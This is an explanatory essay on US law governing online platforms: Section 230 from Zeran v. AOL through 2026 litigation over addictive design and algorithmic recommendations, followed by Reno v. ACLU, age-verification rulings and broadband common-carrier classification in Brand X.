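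When Zeran first called AOL, *Cubby* was the leading ruling on online libel, and *Stratton Oakmont* was still a month away. But he did not sue AOL until April 1996, two months after Section 230 took effect, and the courts applied the statute to his case. His lawyers accepted that AOL was no longer liable as a publisher. They argued that it was still liable as a distributor because Zeran had told it about the libel, just as a newsstand owner would be liable for knowingly selling a libelous paper.

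A federal trial judge in Virginia, T. S. Ellis, ruled for AOL, and in November 1997 the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states agreed. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, writing for the court, reasoned that Zeran's claim was in substance a defamation claim, and that only someone who publishes a statement can be liable for defamation. On this reasoning, a newsstand owner who is liable for knowingly selling a libel must have published it, even though the law treats him more leniently than a newspaper. Distributor liability was therefore "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", and (c)(1) ruled it out.

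Wilkinson argued that under the rule Zeran wanted, each complaint would force a service to investigate quickly, decide whether the message was defamatory and choose whether to risk leaving it up. A print publisher might manage that, but a service with millions of users could not. Because the service could be sued for keeping a message but not for removing one, it would remove whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence speech they disliked just by sending a notice. A service that looked for bad material would also learn about more of it, so moderation would increase its liability, which Congress had tried to prevent.

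The practical argument is stronger than the argument from definitions, and it does not depend on whether an online service is more like a newspaper or a newsstand. Its weakness is that it works only if Congress chose that policy.

### Whether a bookshop is a kind of publisher

In *Doe v. America Online, Inc* (Wells, 2001), Florida's highest court split four to three over Wilkinson's reading. A mother had sued AOL because a man used its chat rooms to market recordings of the sexual abuse of her eleven-year-old son. She alleged that AOL had received complaints about him and had reserved the right to close any account, but neither warned nor suspended him. Wells wrote for the four justices who ruled in AOL's favour. Justice Fred Lewis, dissenting, called Wilkinson's conclusion "a startling non sequitur". Ian Ballon, a lawyer who writes on internet law, had made several of the same objections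 in his article *Zeran v. AOL* (1998).

Much of the dispute concerns the wording. Congress wrote "publisher or speaker" and did not mention distributors, although both New York judges had used "publisher" and "distributor" as opposites. Cox, who co-wrote the provision, used "publisher" in the narrow sense when he told the House that CompuServe escaped liability because it "was not the publisher or editor". Lewis added that if Congress had wanted complete immunity, it could have used "held liable" in (c)(1), as it did in (c)(2). Wilkinson answered that "publisher" is a term from libel law that had long covered anyone who takes part in publication, and that Congress should be presumed to have known this.

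Libel law sometimes counted those who merely passed on other people's words as publishers and sometimes did not. The *Restatement of Torts* says that a person who merely delivers someone else's defamatory matter is liable only if he knows or has reason to know that it is defamatory. It describes that matter as "published by a third person", which implies that the deliverer is not its publisher. The standard textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, contained support for both sides within a few pages. Wilkinson relied on a passage saying that those who make their facilities available to spread other people's writings "may also be regarded" as publishers. Lewis quoted a later page, which describes libraries and news vendors as having a secondary role in spreading what others had "authored and published".

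Judge Ellis had also used a comparison from property law. The Restatement makes a person liable if he knows of a defamatory notice on his land or chattels and unreasonably fails to remove it. The classic example is a tavern owner who leaves a libel on the restroom wall. Lewis compared AOL's board to a telegraph company that sends messages for a fee rather than to a cork noticeboard in a shop. This was risky for his side, because in New York a telephone company could ignore the bishop's complaint without liability. Lewis avoided the problem by applying the bookshop's rule to every kind of carrier.

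I think the critics have the slightly better argument about what "publisher" means, because Congress was responding to Ain, who had used the word to mean something distinct from a bookshop.

The dispute over purpose is harder to settle. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills reported that one purpose of the section was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont* and similar decisions, which had treated services as publishers "because they have restricted access to objectionable material". The committee did not mention *Cubby*. Ballon also noted that Wilkinson attributed to Congress a desire "to promote unfettered speech", when the statute uses "unfettered" to describe a market free of regulation. He argued that if a service is immune whether or not it acts on complaints, it has no legal reason to answer them, which is an odd result for a law meant to encourage screening.

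Ballon also replied to the fear that moderation would create liability. He argued that because (c)(2) protects good-faith screening, a court could not hold a service liable based on what it learned by screening. But (c)(2) covers action "to restrict access", and a moderator who reads a doubtful post and leaves it up has not restricted access to it. A service would have good reason to worry about those posts, so Wilkinson's concern remains.

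Congress could have chosen another rule, and in 1998 it adopted one for copyright that resembles the one Zeran wanted. A company that hosts infringing material can avoid damages if it removes the material promptly after the copyright owner complains. Services have since handled enormous numbers of these notices, so Wilkinson went too far in calling notice-based liability an "impossible burden". He was right about the incentive, though, as people have used false copyright notices to remove lawful criticism. The rule would probably work worse for libel, because a moderator can often compare a copied film with the original but cannot easily check a claim about what a bakery puts in its bread.

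The four Florida justices barely engaged with this argument. Wells mostly quoted Ellis and Wilkinson on the question, and the majority found their reasoning persuasive. Lewis remarked that following an existing opinion from elsewhere might be "somewhat attractive". The majority also extended the rule beyond its original reasoning. Wilkinson had started from the premise that only a publisher can be liable for defamation, but the mother in Florida had not sued for defamation. She alleged negligence and breaches of criminal statutes that punish people who knowingly distribute obscene material or allow its transmission by computer, whether or not they count as publishers under libel law. Wells linked the two cases by describing the advertisements as "analogous to the defamatory publication" in *Zeran*.

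*Zeran* became the prevailing interpretation of Section 230. The Supreme Court of California followed it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), after a lower court had not. Justice Clarence Thomas still objected in *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* (2024) that courts had read Section 230 too broadly.

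## What held and what gave way in Section 230 after 1997

*Zeran* bound only the federal courts in Virginia and four nearby states, but within ten years judges almost everywhere were following it. The federal appeals courts in Denver and Philadelphia adopted Wilkinson's reading in 2000 and 2003. AOL was the defendant in both cases, as it had been in Florida, so its lawyers could cite the company's earlier wins to each new court.

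Judges also applied the reading well beyond libel. A girl joined MySpace at 13 by lying about her age, and a man she met through the site later assaulted her. Her family sued, arguing that MySpace should have checked ages. In 2008 the appeals court in New Orleans upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the family was really complaining about MySpace publishing the messages she and the man had exchanged.

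Easterbrook was the most prominent doubter. In 2003 his court in Chicago heard a suit against a web host by college athletes who had been secretly filmed in changing rooms. Like Ballon, he thought it odd to read a subsection headed "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening" in a way that gave a host no reason to screen. He suggested narrower readings but did not choose one, because the athletes would have lost under any of them.

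California came closest to departing from *Zeran*. Ilena Rosenthal, a women's health campaigner, had posted someone else's article accusing a doctor of stalking, and she left it up after another doctor told her it was false. A California appeal court held that she could be liable as a distributor. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices re-examined Wilkinson's practical argument and agreed with it, though they admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread libels had "disturbing implications". They also reasoned that if California alone allowed such suits, claimants from elsewhere would bring them there. They left any change to the "settled law" to Congress.

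The worry that claimants would flock to California is a reason to follow *Zeran* whether or not Wilkinson was right, and that reason grows stronger with each court that adopts his reading. Judge Crane's vote in *Anson* rested on a similar respect for what had become the law, but he was bound by his own court's decision, while the Californian justices were free to disagree.

### Thomas and the case the Supreme Court did not decide

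The Supreme Court had still never interpreted Section 230 when it declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute between two makers of security software, in October 2020. Justice Thomas agreed with the refusal but explained at length why the Court should take another case on the statute. He began with the distinction between publishers and distributors, then added an argument that Justice Lewis had not made in Florida. The 1996 Act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to knowingly display indecent material to children, which is a form of distributor liability, and Thomas found it odd to suppose that Congress had silently abolished such liability in the same Act.

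He also complained that judges, extending *Zeran*, had protected services that chose and edited the unlawful material themselves. They had also let services use subsection (c)(1) when sued for deleting a post, although Congress had dealt with deletion in (c)(2) and required good faith there. The second complaint is probably his best textual point, because a service that can rely on (c)(1) never has to show good faith.

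Thomas also objected to the dismissal of claims about defective products, citing Matthew Herrick's case. According to Herrick, a former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace, expecting sex. He and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. His situation resembled Zeran's, except that strangers came in person instead of phoning. Herrick sued over the app's lack of safeguards against impersonation, and in 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 barred his claims.

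Thomas acknowledged that he had not had full briefs on the question, and wrote that a narrower reading would only give claimants "a chance to raise their claims in the first place". The main evidence against him is what Congress did after 1997. A House committee wrote in 2002 that courts had "correctly interpreted" the provision and named *Zeran* as an example. In 2018, Congress removed protection against some sex-trafficking claims but left Wilkinson's reading alone. Later legislators cannot tell us what the 1996 Congress meant by "publisher", but they could have corrected the courts and did not.

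The Court then took *Gonzalez v. Google*. Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, died in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in 2015, and her family alleged that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to possible recruits. At the hearing in February 2023, Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". In May the Court held, in an opinion by Thomas in the companion case *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that a platform does not aid a terrorist attack merely by carrying and recommending the group's material the way it does other content. The Gonzalez family's complaint was nearly identical, so the Court sent their case back in a three-page opinion without interpreting Section 230.

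### Helping to make a post unlawful

With no Supreme Court ruling on the issue, claimants looked for ways around *Zeran*. Some argued that the service had helped create the unlawful post and therefore counted as one of its providers.

Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and to choose their preferences on the same points from menus. Housing groups sued for discrimination. In 2008 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the company for asking these questions or for filtering listings by the answers, because in doing so it had "materially" contributed to the alleged illegality. The company was immune for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", where some users had written that they wanted only white housemates,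 because it had neither asked for such remarks nor required them.

Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, reasoned that an estate agent may not ask a buyer's race, and that the question does not become lawful when a website asks it. He wrote that Congress had not meant to create a "lawless no-man's-land on the Internet", which is roughly what Johnson and Post's critics had accused them of wanting. He also told judges to resolve close cases in favour of immunity, so that websites would not face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from fighting off one claim after another.

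The exception has proved narrow. In 2014 another appeals court overturned a $338,000 verdict for a teacher whom anonymous users had defamed on a gossip site. The site's owner had picked the posts and added jeering comments, but he had not supplied the defamatory part. Roommates.com won in the end, because the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that housing discrimination law does not cover choosing a roommate.

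### Suing over the product

Snapchat once had a Speed Filter, which let users show on a photo or video how fast they were moving. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed despite Section 230. The court reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product differs from a publisher's duty to check what it prints, and that Snap could have met its design duty without looking at anyone's messages.

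The parents changed which rule applied by comparing Snap to a manufacturer instead of a publisher, since Section 230 does not address manufacturers. But almost any complaint about a website can be reworded as a complaint about its design. The Speed Filter was an easy case because driving fast for a picture is dangerous even if nobody sees the picture.

The harder test came in Los Angeles, where K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, sued Meta and YouTube over compulsive use that she said began when she was six. According to Crowell's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, she blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, among other features. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, the ABA Journal reports, and campaigners compared the cases with those against the tobacco companies. On March 25, 2026, the jury found for K.G.M. and awarded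 her $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta and the rest from Google.

Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on June 9, finding "substantial evidence" that Meta's design caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta and Google said they would appeal.

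Meta's argument has some force, because nobody scrolls for hours through an empty feed. Other people's posts are part of the cause in a way they were not for the Speed Filter. The tobacco comparison helps K.G.M., because a cigarette contains the thing that addicts the smoker. Features such as a notification at three in the morning are also in her favor, since they have much the same effect whatever the message and Meta could remove them without reading any posts. Algorithmic recommendations are a harder case, because choosing posts is hard to separate from the posts chosen.

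A federal judge handling thousands of similar suits has sorted the features this way. According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), she found that many of the features were tied to Meta's role as a publisher, held that Section 230 barred the claims to that extent, and let the rest go forward. Under that approach, part of a case like K.G.M.'s would survive, and a jury would have to decide how much of the injury came from that part.

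### Editors who are not publishers

Platforms make two claims that seem to conflict. When a state tries to control what they remove, they say that choosing posts is editing, which the First Amendment protects. When someone sues over a post, they say that Section 230 forbids treating them as the post's publisher.

The Supreme Court largely accepted platforms' claim to be editors in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to limit how large platforms remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a platform makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it compiles other people's posts into a feed and leaves some out under its own standards. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do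 online.

Thomas had raised the objection in *Doe v. Snap*, the day after *Moody*, writing that platforms accept responsibility for their sites when it brings constitutional protection but disclaim it as soon as it could make them liable.

The usual reply is that both claims can be true, and that is correct. Under subsection (c)(1), judges may not treat platforms as publishers of other people's information, whether or not they are publishers. The rule would be pointless for companies that did no publishing. Prodigy was plainly editing its boards, and Congress wrote the provision to protect it. The reply doesn't settle whether the arrangement is a good one. A newspaper has the same constitutional right to choose its contents but is still liable for the libels it prints. The extra protection platforms get comes from a statute, which Congress can amend.

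In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia took the supposed conflict as a reason to allow a lawsuit. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. In these videos, people choke themselves until they pass out. The judges reasoned that if *Moody* makes a platform's selection its own speech, a recommendation is not information from "another" provider, and Section 230 does not apply to it. They suggested that a video she had searched for might be different, since TikTok would then look more like a repository than a promoter.

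This reasoning is too broad. Under *Moody*, deleting insults is also an expressive choice, so a service that did no more than Prodigy would be speaking for itself and would lose its protection, which is the result Congress was trying to overturn. Paul Matey, one of the three judges, took a more defensible approach in a separate opinion. He returned to the distinction between publishers and distributors, and would have let the family sue TikTok for knowingly spreading the videos.

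The federal appeals court in Virginia that had decided *Zeran* went the other way in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). M.P.'s father was one of nine people whom Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015, and she alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize Roof. The judges compared ranking posts to a newspaper editor's decision about what goes on the front page. Ain had used the same comparison against Prodigy thirty years earlier, but *Zeran* had since made "traditional editorial functions" the test for immunity, so the comparison now led the court to rule for Meta.

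### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo after absorbing racist conspiracy theories online. In a New York case that raised these arguments, survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, alleging that they had designed addictive platforms that fed him the material. The New York Appellate Division ruled against them three to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) describes the majority as holding that recommending posts is both publishing, which Section 230 immunizes, and editing, which the First Amendment protects. The majority itself called this position "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose".

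The constitutional half of that holding is weaker, because the First Amendment limits lawsuits against newspapers without abolishing them. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued for a middle position before the state's highest court. Under that position, Section 230 should cover recommendations unless they contribute to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech, and should not cover design or engineering decisions that cause harm.

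The Court of Appeals dismissed all the claims on November 23, 2026, by four votes to three. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the grounds differed by defendant. Discord, 4chan, Twitch and Amazon, which owns Twitch, kept their Section 230 dismissal because the complaints never specified which of their features were addictive. Meta, Google and Reddit won on causation. The unsigned majority opinion called the shooter's acts "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", and a footnote limited this conclusion to cases in which the platform harmed the shooter and not the claimants directly.

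Someone like K.G.M. could therefore still sue in New York. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, had "little doubt" that a young user could connect a platform's design to her own mental health. In 2011 the same court had adopted *Zeran*'s test of traditional editorial functions in a dispute over comments on a property blog. Halligan wrote that the test "does little to answer" whether what modern platforms do is a traditional editorial function. The three dissenters, led by Judge Jenny Rivera, would have let the suits against Meta, Google and Reddit proceed.

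Other judges share her unease. *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* describes a 2026 suit against Meta connected with events in Myanmar. The judges raised the statute on their own initiative and criticized how courts apply it, which the post calls judicial activism.

### Immunity from what?

The word "immunity" does not appear in Section 230. Wilkinson used it in *Zeran*, and the term has remained in use. Lawyers distinguish between immunity from liability, which means that a defendant wins in the end, and immunity from suit, which means that it should not have to go through a trial. In 2009 the court that decided *Zeran* described Section 230 as immunity from suit.

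The difference affects when a defendant can appeal. In federal court a party normally has to wait for the final judgment, but a defendant with immunity from suit may appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss the case, because going through a trial would defeat the immunity. Meta tried this in the suits over addictive design, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed its appeal on August 10, 2026.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability. Meta pointed to the statute's statement that "No cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. She read this as overriding state law, in wording that was deliberately somewhat repetitive. She added that Congress is explicit when it means to spare someone a trial, as in an antitrust exemption that mentions a "right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". She conceded that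 earlier panels had used the word "immunity" loosely, but none had decided the point. The only appeals court that had decided it, in Denver in 2016, reached the same answer.

Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, on the blog Techdirt, argue that the statute works because it lets courts dismiss cases early. Otherwise, the cost of a lawsuit can frighten the owner of a small website into deleting lawful posts long before any judgment. They quote Kozinski's line about duck-bites. They also report an objection to Nguyen, who had treated the sentence Meta relied on as one of the "minor modifications" Congress made to the House bill. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, says the negotiators added that sentence on purpose to stop litigation. If he is right, her argument from the drafting history is weak, but her comparison with the antitrust exemption still stands.

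The practical loss is smaller than the critics suggest. A trial judge can still dismiss a suit at the start on Section 230 grounds, and can also permit an early appeal, though the judge in Meta's case had earlier declined to. Services in the western states have lost the automatic right to an early appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss. That loss hurts a small forum more than it hurts Meta, as Cope (2026) argues for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

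The timing was still bad for Meta, because the states' trial was due to begin that week. On August 26, Clausen and Fernandez (2026) reported in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* that Meta would pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end the trial and settle with 47 states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg had been expected to testify. It is unclear whether an appeal would have changed the settlement amount, but Meta settled without a higher court deciding whether Section 230 covered the states' claims.

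### Repeal

Both parties have attacked Section 230. Republicans have mostly complained that platforms delete too much, and Democrats that they leave too much up. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode him. In 2024 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House committee published a draft bill that would have ended the section after 2025 unless Congress replaced it. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal the section two years after becoming law.

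None of these became law, and New York's highest court was still applying the statute in late November 2026. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that month that senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the new defence bill. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The best evidence on what happens when Congress cuts the protection back comes from the 2018 sex-trafficking law. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in the United States within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of those advertisements were lawful, so Wilkinson was right that a service facing liability for its users will drop whatever is not worth defending. The law's benefit was harder to find, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits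 federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used its new criminal offence only once.

The case against the statute rests on people like Zeran and Herrick, who knew exactly which posts were hurting them, told the company, and had no claim against it when it did too little. Suing the author is a poor substitute when he is anonymous or has no money. But the immunity has never been total. *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010), law professor David Ardia's study of the first thirteen years of decisions, found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defence.

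Repealing Section 230 would not fully restore the law of 1995. *Stratton Oakmont* has had no force even in New York since *Lunney*, and *Smith v. California* would still protect services that did not know what they were carrying. But most states would have to decide whether to treat online services like newspapers or bookshops, with very little case law to start from, because *Zeran* has kept the question out of their courts since 1997.

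## The internet as print, broadcast or telephone line

Libel law distinguished newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies by how much each could know about the words it carried. The Supreme Court drew different lines between media when deciding how far the government could regulate them. In 1969 it upheld a federal rule that required a Pennsylvania radio station to give airtime to an author attacked on one of its programmes. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers, in an opinion that did not mention the radio case.

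The Court treated radio differently mainly because frequencies were scarce. More people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies allowed, so the government had to license a few of them. Broadcasts also reach people at home who did not ask for them. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court let the FCC act against a radio station that had played the comedian George Carlin's monologue "Filthy Words" one afternoon, when children might have been listening.

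The government can control telephone companies' prices because they are common carriers, but it has far less power over what people say on their lines. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent recorded messages, known as dial-a-porn, but upheld the ban on obscene messages, a narrower category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect.

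Comparing the internet to radio would have helped Congress restrict what people published online, while comparing it to a telephone network would have helped the FCC regulate the companies that provided internet access. In 1997 the Supreme Court settled whether the radio comparison applied, but the FCC was still changing its position on the telephone comparison in 2024.

### Why the internet was not like radio

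The Communications Decency Act of 1996 (CDA) provoked Barlow's Declaration. Anyone who knowingly sent an "indecent" message to a person under 18, or displayed "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it, faced up to two years in prison. People who checked ages, for instance by requiring a credit card, had a defence. The American Civil Liberties Union, librarians, publishers and online services sued to block it.

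A special three-judge court in Philadelphia made 410 findings of fact, and the two sides had agreed on 356 of them in advance. The description of the internet in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) was therefore largely undisputed. These findings mattered most:

- About 40 million people used the internet, and anyone with a connected computer could publish to all of them.
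- People seldom came across sexual material by accident. A title or a warning usually came first, and a child needed some ability to read and had to take several deliberate steps.
- Parents could already use software that blocked known sites and suggestive words, though not pictures. Reasonably effective software would soon be widely available.
- Nobody could reliably tell a user's age in email or chat rooms. Websites could ask for a credit card or a password, but most noncommercial sites could not afford to, and the government had no evidence that such checks kept minors out.

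Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, used the first two findings against the government's reliance on *Pacifica*. The Court had allowed closer regulation of broadcasting because the government had long supervised it, because frequencies were scarce and because broadcasts intruded on listeners. Stevens found none of these conditions online. On intrusion he relied on *Sable*, in which the Court had reasoned that making a telephone call is "not the same as turning on a radio".

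The opinion is better known for its other comparisons. Stevens wrote that, from a reader's viewpoint, the web was like a vast library and a sprawling mall. He added that a person in a chat room could become a town crier, and a person with a web page could become a pamphleteer. The library and the mall appear in his summary of the facts and play no part in the legal argument. The crier and the pamphleteer matter slightly more to the argument because they illustrate why speech online was not scarce. The argument relies mainly on the comparison with the telephone, because there was already a telephone precedent about the same kind of material.

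Stevens might have struck down the CDA even if he had accepted the comparison with radio. He pointed out that in *Pacifica* the FCC had only restricted when a station could air an indecent programme, and had not sought a criminal penalty. But accepting the comparison would have made other laws much easier to defend. Because the Court rejected it, later restrictions based on what people published online had to pass strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must prove that a law restricts speech as little as possible while serving a compelling interest.

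The CDA failed because software in the home would have restricted adults less than the law. Stevens wrote that under the CDA, a father could go to prison for emailing information on birth control to his 17-year-old at college if people in the college town found it offensive. Anyone who disliked a chat room conversation could also make it a crime to continue by logging on and announcing that his 17-year-old was present.

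### O'Connor's zones

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with much of this but began from the idea of cyberspace as a place. States had long kept children out of bars and adult cinemas, and she saw the CDA as an attempt to create similar "adult zones" online. She thought such a law was valid if adults could still get the material and children had no constitutional right to it.

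Justice O'Connor, citing Lessig, argued that zoning works in the physical world because of geography and identity. A boy who wants to see an adult show must enter the club, where the doorman can see that he is a minor. Cyberspace had some geography, since websites and chat rooms have addresses, but visitors could hide who they were. She compared the CDA to a law that makes it a crime for a bookseller to sell pornographic magazines to anyone once a minor has entered the shop. Speakers in a chat room also had no way to make the minor leave.

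O'Connor expected this to change, because people can rebuild cyberspace. Some websites already asked for an adult identification number, much as a bouncer checks a driving licence. She thought the ban on displaying offensive material could not stand until such checks were available throughout cyberspace, which they were not in 1997. She would have upheld the rest of the law only where an adult knew that everyone receiving a message was a minor.

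Judges who treated servers as land assumed that the rules for land applied to them too. O'Connor instead looked for the features that make zoning fair in a town and found that one was missing. Her approach has drawbacks, because the same law can be unconstitutional in one decade and valid in another, and she didn't say how good the age checks would have to be. Still, her approach describes fairly well what the Court did 28 years later.

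### From *Reno* to *Paxton*

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial sites and material "harmful to minors". In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this law was probably unconstitutional, because filtering software burdened adults less and might work better. Justice Anthony Kennedy sent the case back for trial partly because the findings about technology were five years old. A trial judge made new findings in 2007 and again preferred filters, and the law never took effect.

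Later courts thus kept the rule from *Reno* but rechecked the facts behind it, a better pattern than the one that followed *Zeran*. The rule also spread, and by 2017 broadcasting looked like the exception. As FIRE, a free-speech group, points out, the Court applied strict scrutiny in 2000 to a law on sexual material on cable television. In 2017 it relied on *Reno* to strike down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

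In 2023 Texas required commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Sites that do not comply face fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026). A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The appeals court applied the weakest test, which asks only whether a law is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and upheld the requirement.

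On June 27, 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three under a third test, intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains Justice Thomas's reasoning for the majority. In 1968 the Court had let New York punish a shop owner for selling a minor magazines that adults could legally buy. Such material is unprotected when a minor seeks it, and Thomas reasoned that a state with the power to keep it from minors must also have the power to check ages. The burden on adults was therefore "only incidental", so intermediate scrutiny applied. Under that test, a law must not be substantially broader than an important government interest requires, but the state need not choose the least restrictive method.

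Thomas had joined Stevens's opinion in *Reno*, and he now had to explain why it did not control the case. His first answer was that the two federal laws had in effect banned the material for everyone and offered age checks only as a defence. That argument fits the CDA, which covered chat rooms where nobody could check ages. It is weaker for the 1998 law, which, like the Texas one, applied to commercial sites and protected those that verified ages. A publisher who checks ages is safe whether the legislature calls the check a duty or a defence. Justice Kagan, in dissent, counted four earlier cases where the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws of this kind.

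His second answer was that the internet had changed. He cited the figure, quoted in the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), that 95 percent of American teenagers have access to a smartphone. Many of them can get online almost anywhere, whereas the findings in *Reno* concerned software on a home computer. He also wrote, as quoted in ABA Journal, that "Unlike a store clerk, a website operator cannot look at its visitors". O'Connor had noticed the same difference in 1997 and thought it was a reason to strike the CDA down, because a website that could not recognize children would have to withhold material from adults too. By the time Thomas wrote, websites had established ways of checking age, and he used the difference to justify requiring proof of it.

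Comparing a website's age check to a shop's obscures what happens to the proof of age afterwards. A clerk glances at a driving licence and hands it back, while a website operator may keep a record of who watched what. Kagan worried that the operator might sell that record or "be hacked or subpoenaed". EFF adds that the growth of the internet has increased both the number of children who can get online and the number of adults who must identify themselves.

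Smartphones are a good reason to ask again whether filters work, but strict scrutiny already includes that question. The majority could have updated the facts and kept the test, which Kagan thought the Texas law might well have passed. The majority's choice of an easier test matters more for future laws than for this one. By August 2025 more than 20 states had age-check laws for sexual material, according to the Congressional Research Service, and an appeals court had directed a ruling in favour of Indiana's.

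Easley calls *Paxton* a turning point. The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicts a limited effect, because sexual material is the only kind of speech the Court protects for adults but not for minors. In 2011, for example, the Court refused to treat violent video games the same way. The narrower reading is more logical, though a legislature that wants age checks for social media will cite the case. *Paxton* did not revive the comparison with radio, and Thomas's comparison with a shop came from a case about printed magazines.

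### Carrying and processing

The second question concerned the company that runs the wire. Congress had modelled telephone regulation partly on railway regulation. As common carriers, telephone companies must charge reasonable prices, connect with other networks and pay into a fund that supports service in places where it is expensive. In 1980 the FCC decided that these duties should cover "basic" services, such as an ordinary call, but not "enhanced" services, in which a computer processed information sent over the line.

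Congress wrote a similar distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act defines "telecommunications" as transmitting information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this to the public offers a telecommunications service and is a common carrier. An information service is "the offering of a capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". A company that offers only this is not a common carrier.

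The distinction suited the technology of 1996, when most people online used a modem to dial an internet provider over an ordinary telephone line. The telephone company carried the call and the provider supplied internet access, so there were usually two companies and two services. In 1998 the FCC classified internet access as an information service and DSL, a faster method of sending data over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. Cable companies then began selling the line and the access together, and in 2002 the FCC ruled that the package was a single information service.

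### A car or a pizza

In *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether cable companies that sold broadband were common carriers. If they were, Brand X, a small internet provider in California, would have gained a right to use their lines. Everyone agreed that cable broadband used telecommunications, but the justices disagreed about whether a cable company "offers" telecommunications to its customers or only uses it to provide a different service.

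Thomas, writing for six justices, compared broadband to a car. It would be odd to say that a car dealer also offers engines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared with Competing ISPs* (2005) summarizes the argument that the parts of broadband worked together like those of a car, and were not separate products like pets and leashes.

Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, imagined calling a pizzeria to ask whether it offers delivery. An employee says no, but that if you order a pizza he will bake it and bring it to your house. Scalia thought any sensible person would conclude that the pizzeria offers delivery, and that a cable company likewise offers transmission.

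Neither comparison proves anything about cable, since each man chose a product that already had the feature he needed. Still, the products differ in whether customers want one part without the other. Drivers don't want a car without its engine, but many people would be happy to have the delivery man bring another restaurant's pizza. In 2005 many cable customers still used their provider's email and home page, so the car was a fair description. It has become less fair as customers have come to get nearly everything from other companies over the provider's line.

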